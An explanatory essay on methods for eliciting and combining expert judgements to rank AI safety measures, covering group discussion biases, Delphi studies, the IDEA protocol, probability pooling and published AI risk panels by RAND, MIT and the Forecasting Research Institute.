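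Groups tend to discuss facts that many members know, partly because more people can bring them up. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. On an AI panel, everyone may have read the same paper on audits, while only the lawyer knows that auditors have no legal right to enter a company's offices. The panel is then more likely to discuss the paper than the lack of legal access.

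The nominal group technique reduces several of these problems. Experts write down their ideas silently before anyone speaks, then take turns presenting them, so junior members get the same chance to contribute as senior ones. They vote privately, which reduces conformity. The technique does less to prevent polarisation or the tendency to discuss what everyone already knows, because its third step is still a discussion. An organiser can help by asking each expert beforehand for one relevant fact that the others probably don't know, and reading these out first. Delphi studies go further by hiding who holds each view.

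### Group rankings of the same risks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues spent years testing how groups rank risks, though not safety measures. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, observed that earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible. In their method, experts first define the risks, choose the attributes that matter, and describe every risk on a standard summary sheet. Other people, who may be members of the public, then use the sheets to rank the risks. To test the method, the team invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

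In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had 218 risk managers rank the school's risks, both individually and in groups. In one procedure, people put the risks in order directly. In the other, they judged how much each attribute mattered, and the researchers calculated a ranking from those judgments and the sheets. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings for both individuals and groups. Different people and different groups also produced similar rankings, even when people disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Participants were highly satisfied with how their groups had decided and with the results. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of high-variance risks.

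A regulator may still have reason to hold a meeting even if groups and individuals produce similar rankings. The satisfaction figures suggest that people who took part in a decision may be more willing to support it. But satisfaction isn't evidence of accuracy, since a group that agreed on a mistaken ranking could be just as satisfied.

Later versions of the method make it easier to see what the discussion changed. RAND's 2010 slides on homeland security describe workshops of 8 to 20 people lasting five to six hours. Each participant ranks the risks, sees a ranking calculated from her views on the attributes, and revises her first ranking. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking. Finally, each participant ranks the risks once more individually, and may depart from the group's ranking. Comparing each participant's revised ranking with her last one shows how much her ranking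 changed during the discussion, and the last rankings show who still disagrees.

Agreement tends to grow during the exercise. In *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, agreement increased among Chinese participants, and their cultural differences from earlier American participants had no substantial effect on how well the method worked. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) extended the method to environmental hazards in *Ecological Risk Ranking*, in which 23 laypeople ranked ten hazards in a fictional county.

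Growing agreement is hard to interpret. Before any discussion, the earlier panel of five had a Kendall's W of 0.36. Suppose that after discussion Expert 5, who had ranked A last, moves it up to second place. W rises to 0.55, whether she learned something about A or grew tired of being outvoted. The organiser can only find out which by asking her why she moved it.

Another study, *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, compared the method with a nationally representative survey of Americans and found that the method's rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. The difference can't be attributed to the discussion alone, because the method also includes the summary sheets and several rounds of private ranking.

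The sheets are also the main obstacle to copying the method for AI safety. A sheet for a school risk can include figures that help people compare it with the others. A sheet for whistleblower protections at an AI company would have to leave blank the most important figure, how much harm the measure prevents. An organiser can still copy the standard description of each measure and the sequence of private and group rankings. The organiser should also publish more than the final order. Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck (2000), in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, argued that decision makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

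### From survey to workshop in medical research

Medical research has a well-established way of combining a survey with a discussion. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians decide which unanswered questions about an illness researchers should tackle first. The organisers collect questions through an open survey, merge duplicates and remove questions that research has already answered. They narrow the list with a second survey, then hold a workshop based on the nominal group technique, where participants choose the top ten. Participants rank the questions in small groups with a neutral facilitator, the organisers combine the rankings, and the participants reconsider the result.

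In a partnership on Parkinson's disease that reported in 2014, about 1,000 people sent in questions, which the organisers reduced to 94. A second survey, of 475 people, cut the list to 26, and 27 people at a workshop then chose the top ten from it. The survey removed 68 questions without discussion, but the workshop didn't have to follow its order, so a question ranked twentieth in the survey could finish in the top ten and one ranked first could drop out. The final order therefore reflects the views of the 27 people at the workshop.

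Participants may have good reasons to overturn the survey's order. They may notice that two questions overlap, or hear from a patient how badly a neglected symptom affects daily life. But they may also just follow the most persuasive person. A useful check is to count how many of the survey's top ten are also in the workshop's. If the workshop had picked ten of the 26 at random, we would expect about four to be in both lists. If nine are, the discussion confirmed the survey, but if only four are, the organisers ought to explain what the participants learned.

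A regulator could run the same sequence for AI safety measures, but it might gain less from the workshop. Doctors can learn from patients, who know things about their illness that their doctors don't, and patients can learn from doctors. Specialists in AI safety often know the same papers, and sometimes the same people. To get a similar benefit, the regulator would need to invite people with different experience, such as auditors, hospital managers and fraud investigators.

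### What AI safety groups have published

The survey by Uuk and colleagues began with a workshop on 14 June 2024 at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre based at the University of California, Berkeley. Before the workshop, 15 attendees rated 37 measures by how effective each was likely to be over the next five years. In the discussion, attendees stressed that no single measure is enough, that much depends on how well companies carry the measures out, and that companies shouldn't be left to supervise themselves.

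The list shrank from 37 measures to 27 in the final survey. Uuk and colleagues merged the governance measures, combined the two on sharing information, and folded staged release of open models into staged deployment in general. Six measures disappeared as separate items, including labels for AI-generated content and limits on deepfakes, which were among the five lowest rated. Uuk and colleagues also added two measures, an outside check on how companies test their models and a duty to share safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

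Some of the survey's wording also changed. Risk thresholds were first on the list of highest-rated measures, with the comment that they would be "effective if identified by legitimate 3rd parties". The final survey described thresholds "set by a third-party". The instructions first asked people to imagine that each measure was well executed. The final version also asked them to imagine that the law required it and a competent regulator oversaw it, which fits the attendees' worry about self-regulation. Uuk and colleagues say they refined the list through this consultation, but don't say which remarks led to which changes.

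The published results include a chart of all the ratings, a summary of the discussion, and one unsigned sample comment on each of the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated measures. The chart shows where the ratings were spread out, but a single comment per measure gives little sense of why. The attendees didn't rate the measures again, so nobody can tell whether the workshop changed their minds. Four of their top five measures later made the list of eight priorities, and the one left out was spending more on safety relative to capabilities.

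*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a negotiated statement on a much larger scale, and it covers research rather than measures in general. A committee of eight wrote a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and other published research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it in writing and at a meeting on 26 April 2025, and several rounds of revision followed. The final document is intended to capture "points of broad consensus". It sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, but doesn't number its priorities.

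Part of the work was agreeing on terms, because researchers use words such as "control" and "validation" in different senses. Song and colleagues included a glossary that defines the terms for their own text, without claiming that these definitions are better than others. Participants spoke as individuals, and the document lists their names. But the account of the process describes no vote or way to register dissent, so a reader can't tell whether everyone on the list supports every priority.

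*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the statement after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. It added society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse as a fourth area, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also added lists of priorities for seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control. The lists name about 35 research directions, and another five apply to all seven policy areas, so a funder who can pay for four would still have to choose among them. The summary reports "a high level of expert agreement" but gives no figure for it.

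Competing companies and governments were able to sign up to these lists partly because, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note, agreeing on where research should go and sharing much of what is learned does little or no harm to any party's competitive position. The need for rivals to agree may also limit what the lists contain. A company will oppose a measure that would slow its products, and in a negotiation an opponent can often get a sentence softened or removed. The statement doesn't cover policy research, so it gives regulators no guidance on reporting duties or whistleblower laws.

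Jackson and colleagues' paper on the workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling presents open questions and an unnumbered list of research priorities, and for many points it states how far the participants agreed. They broadly agreed that tests of AI systems should fit specific risk scenarios, and there was an emerging consensus that the field needs several risk models instead of one. They did not agree on how often to update the models. Some had concerns about using language models in place of human experts, though there was also strong interest in testing the idea. This is more informative than a list of agreed points, but the paper gives no names or counts, so "some participants" could mean two people or ten. It also combines the discussion with the organisers' later analysis, which makes it hard to know who held which view.

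Climate science has a more developed procedure. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) seeks reasoned agreement over repeated meetings instead of voting. When IPCC authors can't agree, they use standard phrases tied to probabilities, describe the competing interpretations, and attach dissenters' comments. Bommasani argues that AI policy has no established process like this and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should start one.

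Participants at the risk-modelling workshop also saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but were more wary. They noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had left it open to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that it had tended to understate the pace of climate change. Both descriptions can be right, because a long report can record dissent while people still negotiate over the few sentences ministers read.

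Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. By that standard, a group that agrees audits are the best safety measure hasn't reached a scientific consensus, because most of the evidence is missing. A regulator would do better to have the group work on questions that discussion can settle, such as what each measure means, which ones overlap, and which ones work only alongside others. The members could rank the measures privately before and after the discussion, and the regulator could publish both lists.

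## What does the Delphi method add to anonymous judgement?

In a meeting, experts hear one another's reasons, but they also see who holds each view, so a famous or talkative colleague can sway the rest. In a Delphi study, experts answer a series of questionnaires without ever meeting, and they see one another's reasons without the names.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s. In one of the first trials, they asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. Estimates in Delphi panels usually converge in this way, but the trial could not show whether 360 was any closer to the truth than 5,000, because no such attack ever took place.

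### Round by round

In the first round, each expert privately rates or ranks every measure and writes a sentence or two explaining her answers. The organiser can also ask which measures are missing and add them for the next round. *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* describes a modified Delphi study in which experts first proposed strategies against disinformation independently, then deliberated over the proposals, and finally rated and ranked them.

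Between rounds the organiser removes the names, counts the answers and groups the reasons. In the second round each expert sees her earlier answer beside the spread of everyone's answers and the arguments for them, and she can keep or revise her answer. Many organisers ask anyone who stays far from the middle to explain why, and the whole panel sees her explanation in the third round.

The organiser should also choose a stopping rule before the study starts. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds, such as three. Stopping when the panel agrees gives her a reason to keep asking until the dissenters give up. A better rule is to stop when the answers stop changing. In 1975 Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer suggested stopping once the distribution of answers to a question shifts by less than about 15% between rounds. Under that rule, a panel that stays split six to four has finished, and the organiser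 reports the split.

She then combines the last round's answers with the same rules she would use for a single survey, such as mean rank or Kemeny's rule. The Delphi method can therefore change the list only if experts change their answers or drop out.

### Argument, pressure and drop-out

Suppose ten experts rate mandatory audits from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). In the first round, two of them give audits a 2. By the last round nobody does, and this could have happened in several ways:

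| | Ratings | Mean | Share within one point of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 80% |
| Last round, if the two doubters were persuaded | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 100% |
| Last round, if they gave in | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 100% |
| Last round, if they left | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.25 | 100% |

Panelists who doubted a measure in the first round may have raised their ratings because they learned something. For example, they may have believed that auditors would have no right to see a company's unreleased models, then read a colleague's note pointing to a law that grants that right. They may instead have raised their ratings because eight others had rated the measure higher and a 2 looked foolish, or they may have been too busy or annoyed to answer again. The last round shows near-complete agreement in all three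 cases, so a regulator who reads only that round can't tell which one happened.

Hiding names reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it, because panelists can still see from the chart of answers where the majority stands. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tested this in a Delphi study on teacher training. They told the panel that it had rated one goal highly when the goal had scored below average, and in the next round the panel rated it well above average. Nobody had offered an argument for the goal, so the false chart alone seems to have changed the ratings.

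Drop-out can do as much damage. Michal Bardecki reported in 1984 that respondents with more extreme views were more likely to abandon a Delphi study than those near the average. When they leave, the spread of answers narrows even if nobody has changed their mind.

Drop-out is the easiest of these effects to detect, because the organiser can recalculate the first-round mean using only the people who finished. In the table, the eight who stayed had a mean of 4.25 at both the start and the end, so the apparent rise from 3.8 was entirely due to the two departures. Telling persuasion from pressure is harder. The organiser can ask everyone who changes an answer what changed it. An expert who cites a law she hadn't known about has probably learned something, while one who says "I was out of line with the group" is admitting to conformity. The organiser could also show half the panel only the reasons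 and the other half only the chart, then compare how far each half moves.

In a 1996 forecasting experiment by Gene Rowe and George Wright, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics or no feedback. But when they did change their forecasts, the new ones tended to be more accurate. For an organiser who wants a better answer, small changes after a panel has read the arguments can therefore be a good sign.

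### How well has the method done?

Revision can improve an estimate even when the experts learn nothing new from one another, if those who know least change their answers most. Suppose audits would prevent 40 accidents. Four experts know the subject and answer 40, while six guess and answer 10, so the average is 22. The organiser sends that average to everyone. If the four keep their answers and the six move halfway towards the average, the answers draw closer together and the average rises to 25.6, which is nearer the truth. If instead the six keep their answers and the four move halfway, the answers also draw closer together, but the average falls to 18.4, which is further from the truth.

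Rowe and Wright found that the people who were most accurate at the start changed their forecasts least, which can help a Delphi panel become more accurate. But they could identify those people because the questions had known answers. Without outcome data, a panel on AI safety measures can't tell whether someone who won't change their ranking knows more than the others or has a financial interest, such as a job at a firm that sells audits.

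Reviews disagree about whether the Delphi method improves accuracy. Fred Woudenberg reviewed Delphi studies with numerical answers in 1991 and found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. He attributed the consensus mainly to pressure from the group statistics that participants see. Rowe and Wright's 1999 count of experiments was more favourable. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about as accurate in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about as accurate in two. They showed no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique.

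On questions of fact, the evidence favours a Delphi study over an open meeting, and probably over a one-round survey too. These results may not carry over well to safety measures. Most of the studies used general-knowledge questions or short-term forecasts, because the answers could be checked, and many used students. On such questions, some panellists know more than others, and a good argument can often settle the matter. A panel asked whether a duty to report incidents would prevent more harm than audits may have no members who know more than the rest, and no argument that could settle the question.

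The organiser of a Delphi study can publish the first-round and final rankings, just as she could publish the rankings from before and after a meeting. She needs no extra survey to do this, because the first round is already an anonymous one-round survey.

### RAND's panel on laws and policies

The main Delphi study of AI safety measures comes from RAND itself. In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts whether each of 11 categories of law and policy could push people towards behaviour that makes a catastrophe less likely. The catastrophes included large cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems.

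The panel rated the desirability and feasibility of most categories as uncertain. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. Because the panel was unenthusiastic about most categories, "most promising" here means better than the alternatives, and regulators shouldn't take it to mean that disclosure incentives would be enough.

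The experts also became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on. The doubters may have had better arguments. For example, one expert might have persuaded others by explaining that no agency has the staff to supervise audits. But pressure to conform could produce the same trend, and so could events outside the study. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. Experts who answered in February knew more about the new government's intentions than they had a month earlier, and might have lowered their ratings for that reason, regardless of the feedback.

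Drop-out may also explain the change in scores. RAND gives the panel as 24, whereas an unsigned summary of Romanosky and colleagues on the website ThinkTankWeekly gives 16. The summary is a weak source, and it conflicts with RAND in describing nearly all the categories as desirable. If both numbers are right, perhaps because only 16 people finished, the eight departures could account for much of the change. Suppose the 24 rated the feasibility of audits at 3.0 on average in the first round, and the eight who left were the optimists, with an average of 3.5. The other 16 would have averaged 2.75 in that round, so the panel's score would fall by 0.25 even if nobody changed their mind.

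Some of the panel's conclusions don't depend on how the trend arose. The experts thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision makers to concentrate on the more promising categories of measures that states, industry and non-profit organisations can pursue without federal action. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued or prosecuted for testing AI systems in good faith. This advice is useful to somebody who has to act in the United States now, but less useful for judging which measures would prevent the most harm if a government did adopt them.

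### Would it work, or would it pass?

In the RAND order, companies and researchers could largely start the top two measures by themselves, while the measures at the bottom need a government to compel somebody. The list would probably have looked much the same if the experts had ranked the categories only by how easily the United States could introduce them in 2025. The experts may have had other reasons for the order. For example, they might think that mandatory standards are also less effective because they go out of date before an agency can revise them. But the order is poor evidence that audits would do little to reduce risk.

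The survey by Uuk and colleagues set politics aside by telling a different group of experts to assume that audits were required by law and that the regulator was capable. For every risk in the survey, most respondents agreed that third-party audits would work. They were therefore rating mandatory audits, which RAND's panel put near the bottom.

An expert could give both answers without contradicting herself, because she may think that audits would work well if Congress required them but that Congress won't require them. The wording can't explain all of the difference between the two panels, though. Uuk's 76 respondents were different people from RAND's panel, more than three times as many, and not all American. They also judged four risks, including harmful bias, whereas RAND's panel considered only catastrophes. An organiser would have to put both questions to the same people to find out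 how much the wording matters.

Whether a ranking should account for feasibility depends on who will use it. A forecaster should mark a measure down for the chance that nobody introduces it, and a regulator should mark it down for the chance that companies carry it out badly. A company deciding what to do in its own laboratories can ignore whether Congress is likely to require audits, because it can hire an auditor itself. A senator with a deciding vote on a bill to require audits should not mark audits down because the Senate is unlikely to pass the bill, since its chances depend partly on her vote.

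This last case shows how a ranking that blends effect and feasibility can become self-fulfilling. Experts rank a measure low because they expect legislators to reject it, and legislators then reject it because of the low ranking. The remedy is to ask about effect and feasibility separately and publish the answers separately, so that readers can combine them to suit their own position. Separating them also makes the results easier to apply elsewhere, because the odds of passing an audit law differ greatly between Washington and Brussels, while the effect of an audit on a model used in both places should not.

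In a study of European AI governance that began in April 2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked experts to rate statements about the future separately for desirability and likelihood. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 86% thought it desirable that strong instruments of global AI governance, such as treaties, should exist by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. When asked whether governments would severely restrict ever larger models because of safety concerns, 48% thought this desirable and 46% thought it unlikely. Asked whether AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, 81% thought this likely and nobody thought it desirable.

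If the panel had combined these answers into one score, global governance would have ended up somewhere in the middle, indistinguishable from a proposal that everyone found mildly useful and fairly likely. With separate ratings, a policymaker can see that experts want global governance but have little hope of getting it.

Feasibility can influence experts' answers even when the question doesn't mention it. Several experts on Ojanen's panel stressed the value of citizen participation in their comments, yet the panel ranked it last among priorities for AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that feasibility concerns may explain this. One expert's comment points to a different explanation, that citizens can take part only once there are working institutions to take part in.

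On voluntary measures, the European panel seems to disagree with RAND's. In its second round, 80% rejected the idea that European policy should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. This may be partly because only one of the 19 people in that round came from industry. But whether policy should rely on a measure is also a more demanding question than whether the measure is among the more promising options, and Europe had just agreed on an AI law, while an American panel could not count on one. An expert who objects to voluntary standards where binding ones are possible might reasonably welcome them in a country with no prospect of binding ones.

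The European study was a policy Delphi, a variant that Murray Turoff proposed in 1970 to bring out disagreements about policy rather than settle them. Ojanen and colleagues departed a long way from the usual procedure. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round, did not ask anyone to reconsider earlier answers, and let new people join. Seven of the 19 people in the second round had not taken part in the first, so a change in the results between rounds could not have been interpreted as a change of mind.

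The second round did add a better questionnaire. The first round had shown the researchers which subjects divided the panel and which questions were hard to answer, so they wrote shorter, more concrete items about policy. A regulator with thirty vaguely worded measures could get much of this benefit from a pilot survey, without committing experts to three rounds.

### Risks with and without mitigations

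The largest Delphi study on AI followed the standard procedure more closely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy and seven kinds of actor, such as developers and users, were to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

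In the later rounds the experts saw their colleagues' anonymous comments, summaries of those comments, and charts of the group's answers. The summaries for the severity questions were AI-generated. Some experts wrote replies. One was surprised that more colleagues had not seen a danger from toxic content in arts and entertainment, and pointed to sexual chatbots. Another complained that others overlooked how often users deliberately provoke a model into producing toxic content. An ordinary survey would have recorded these experts' ratings but not their replies to colleagues.

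But experts also had a strong incentive to leave their answers unchanged. An expert who claimed knowledge of eight risks, which was about average, faced some 240 questions. To spare people from re-entering everything, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers. This probably kept many people from dropping out, but it also means that an unchanged rating may come from an expert who weighed the arguments and rejected them, or from one who clicked "next" without reconsidering.

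The comments did show when experts were answering different questions. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the harm scales covered only people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts disagreed about whether to rate harm to the AI or harm to humans, which the researchers would have had little reason to suspect from the ratings alone. The disagreement remained after three rounds, so the researchers left the risk out of their main figures and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that experts thought it unimportant.

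For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on the five-point scale, with a minimum share falling exactly on it. That share is more than 60% in the paper's main text but more than 50% in a supplement. For the risk with the fewest raters, 34, the minimum is 21 people under the first threshold and 18 under the second.

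Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases in which the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those in which it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers concluded that experts agree about the extremes and differ about the middle. They may well be right, but the consensus rule itself could also contribute to the difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the ratings must be 5, so the 50% condition is always met. If the median is 3, the condition can fail even when the ratings are close together. For example, if 25% of experts choose 2, 45% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, every rating is within a point of the median, but the panel doesn't meet the rule for consensus.

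The part of the study that comes nearest to safety measures is a pair of scenarios. Experts judged the severity of each risk first on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. For four of the risks, the average chance that experts gave to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, changed as follows:

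| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | about 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers) | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

Experts expected mitigations to help with all 24 risks. Even with mitigations in place, they gave five of the risks, including the first three in the table, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

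A ranking of where mitigation does most good depends on how one measures the reduction. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both fall by roughly ten percentage points, but competitive dynamics falls much further in proportion to where it started. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website that presents the results, describes its severity charts as ranked by how much mitigations reduce average severity. Those reductions all lie between 0.36 and 0.53 on a five-point scale, so small changes in the ratings could reorder much of the list.

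The paper acknowledges deeper reasons for caution. Experts may predict a larger drop in a risk because they rated it high to begin with or because they think it is easier to reduce, and the study's design can't separate the two. The researchers also kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that details such as a percentage of national income would anchor people's answers. One expert may therefore have imagined voluntary testing by a few companies, while another imagined an international inspection regime. The averages combine estimates for these different packages, and no one knows what each expert had in mind.

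The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work, so they suggest that a separate Delphi study could assess mitigations for effectiveness and tractability. That study would help the regulator with thirty measures and staff for four only if its organisers named the measures, described what each would involve, and asked the experts how much of the risk each would remove.

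## Can experts estimate how much risk each measure removes?

An organiser can ask each expert how likely a particular harm is with and without a measure, instead of asking for a ranking. The difference is the expert's estimate of the risk the measure removes, and the organiser can then rank the measures by that difference.

risk removed = P(harm without the measure) − P(harm with the measure)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion next year. She expects audits to lower that chance to 3% and emergency drills to lower it to 4.8%. By her estimates, audits would remove ten times as much risk as drills, which a ranking could not show. Drills would therefore remove more risk per dollar only if they cost less than a tenth as much as audits.

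The question has to name an event that everyone would recognise, with a size, a place and a date. It also has to make clear whether "if the law passes" means learning that the law has passed or causing it to pass. Governments often pass safety laws because something has frightened them, so the passing of a law is a sign of danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk of harm next year is high (2%) and an 80% chance that it is low (0.2%). Parliament would pass a certain law in 80% of the high-risk cases and 10% of the low-risk ones, and the law would halve the risk in either case. An expert who calculates correctly will estimate a 0.7% chance of harm if the law passes and 0.3% if it doesn't. Her answers make the law look harmful, even though it halves the risk. To avoid this, the organiser can ask her to imagine that the law was passed by lottery, with everything else unchanged.

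### The IDEA protocol

Several research groups collect such estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is related to the Delphi method.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best estimate, and how confident she is that the truth lies between the first two. She also writes down her reasons.
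2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's numbers and reasons and talk them over with a facilitator. They don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and share evidence.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives all four numbers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second set of numbers with a fixed rule, usually an average. She can add performance weights if she has test questions.

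Cooke's classical model asks the expert for values at fixed percentiles. In the IDEA protocol, the expert chooses her own range and then states how confident she is that it contains the true value, which the protocol's designers think reduces overconfidence.

Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to put their ranges on a common footing before comparing them. The usual way is to stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion:

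adjusted low = best − (best − low) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

The highest value is adjusted the same way. Suppose one expert gives a lowest value of 2%, a best estimate of 4% and a highest value of 12%, with 60% confidence, and a colleague gives 3%, 4% and 5%, with 90% confidence. Adjusted to 80% confidence, the first expert's range becomes 1.3% to 14.7% and the colleague's becomes 3.1% to 4.9%.

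The adjustment can fail when risks are small. If an expert gives a lowest value of 0.1% and a best estimate of 0.3%, with 50% confidence, the adjusted low is −0.02%, which is impossible. Cutting the range off at zero hides the problem, so it is better to fit a curve that stays between 0% and 100%.

### Pooling small probabilities

The organiser now has one probability per expert and wants a single figure. She can take the mean or the median, or she can average the odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the m experts' odds together, takes the m-th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

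pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ)^(1/m), and pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

When experts give answers such as 30%, 40% and 50%, the three methods nearly agree. They can differ widely when the risk is small, because one expert's answer may be a thousand times another's. Here are five invented experts estimating the annual chance of a disaster:

| | No new measure | With filters | With audits |
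|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| Expert 3 | 0.3% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Expert 4 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Expert 5 | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| **Mean** | 2.28% | 1.25% | 1.94% |
| **Median** | 0.3% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 0.32% | 0.25% | 0.18% |

Filters come out ahead if the experts' estimates are combined by the mean, removing 1.03 percentage points of risk compared with 0.34 for audits. Audits come out ahead by the median (0.15 points compared with 0.03) and by the geometric mean of odds (0.14 compared with 0.07). Audits would also beat filters, by four votes to one, if the organiser turned each expert's answers into a ranking.

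Expert 5's answer causes the disagreement because it makes up 88% of the sum used to calculate the mean. If the regulator thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10% matters far more than the differences among the other answers. If she suspects that Expert 5 misread the question or doesn't think carefully about small numbers, the median limits the effect of that answer.

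An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if new evidence triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds triple too, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. But a single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero. If Expert 1 had answered 0% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, while the geometric mean would have fallen to zero.

### Forecasts of an epidemic with and without safeguards

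The best-known exercise of this kind on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and how it would change again with safeguards in place.

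The institute gave the experts' medians in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Assumption | Annual risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of specialists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

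Under one safeguard, companies would protect AI models against jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its rules), and the most advanced models would have to stay proprietary so that nobody could download and alter them. The other safeguard would legally require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

On these figures, the two safeguards together reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. If each annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards, 4% with them and 3% at the baseline.

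Press coverage mixed up the two AI scenarios. TIME reported the jump to 1.5% and then said the safeguards would bring the risk back to 0.4%, but the experts applied the safeguards to the other scenario, which started at 1.25%.

The median answer to each question may also come from a different expert, so "the median expert" may not be one person who holds all these views. Suppose three experts put the risk without a safeguard at 1%, 2% and 3%. The first two think the safeguard would change nothing, and the third thinks it would cut the risk to 0.5%. The median falls from 2% to 1%, although most of the panel expects no effect. An organiser should therefore calculate each expert's own reduction and publish the median of those.

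A median also doesn't show how far apart the forecasters are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists an almost identical question before the forecasters learned the results of a laboratory trial. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, so the middle half of the group spanned a factor of 200. If one of the 77 had answered 20% instead of 1%, the mean would have risen by about 0.25 percentage points, nearly as much as the median itself.

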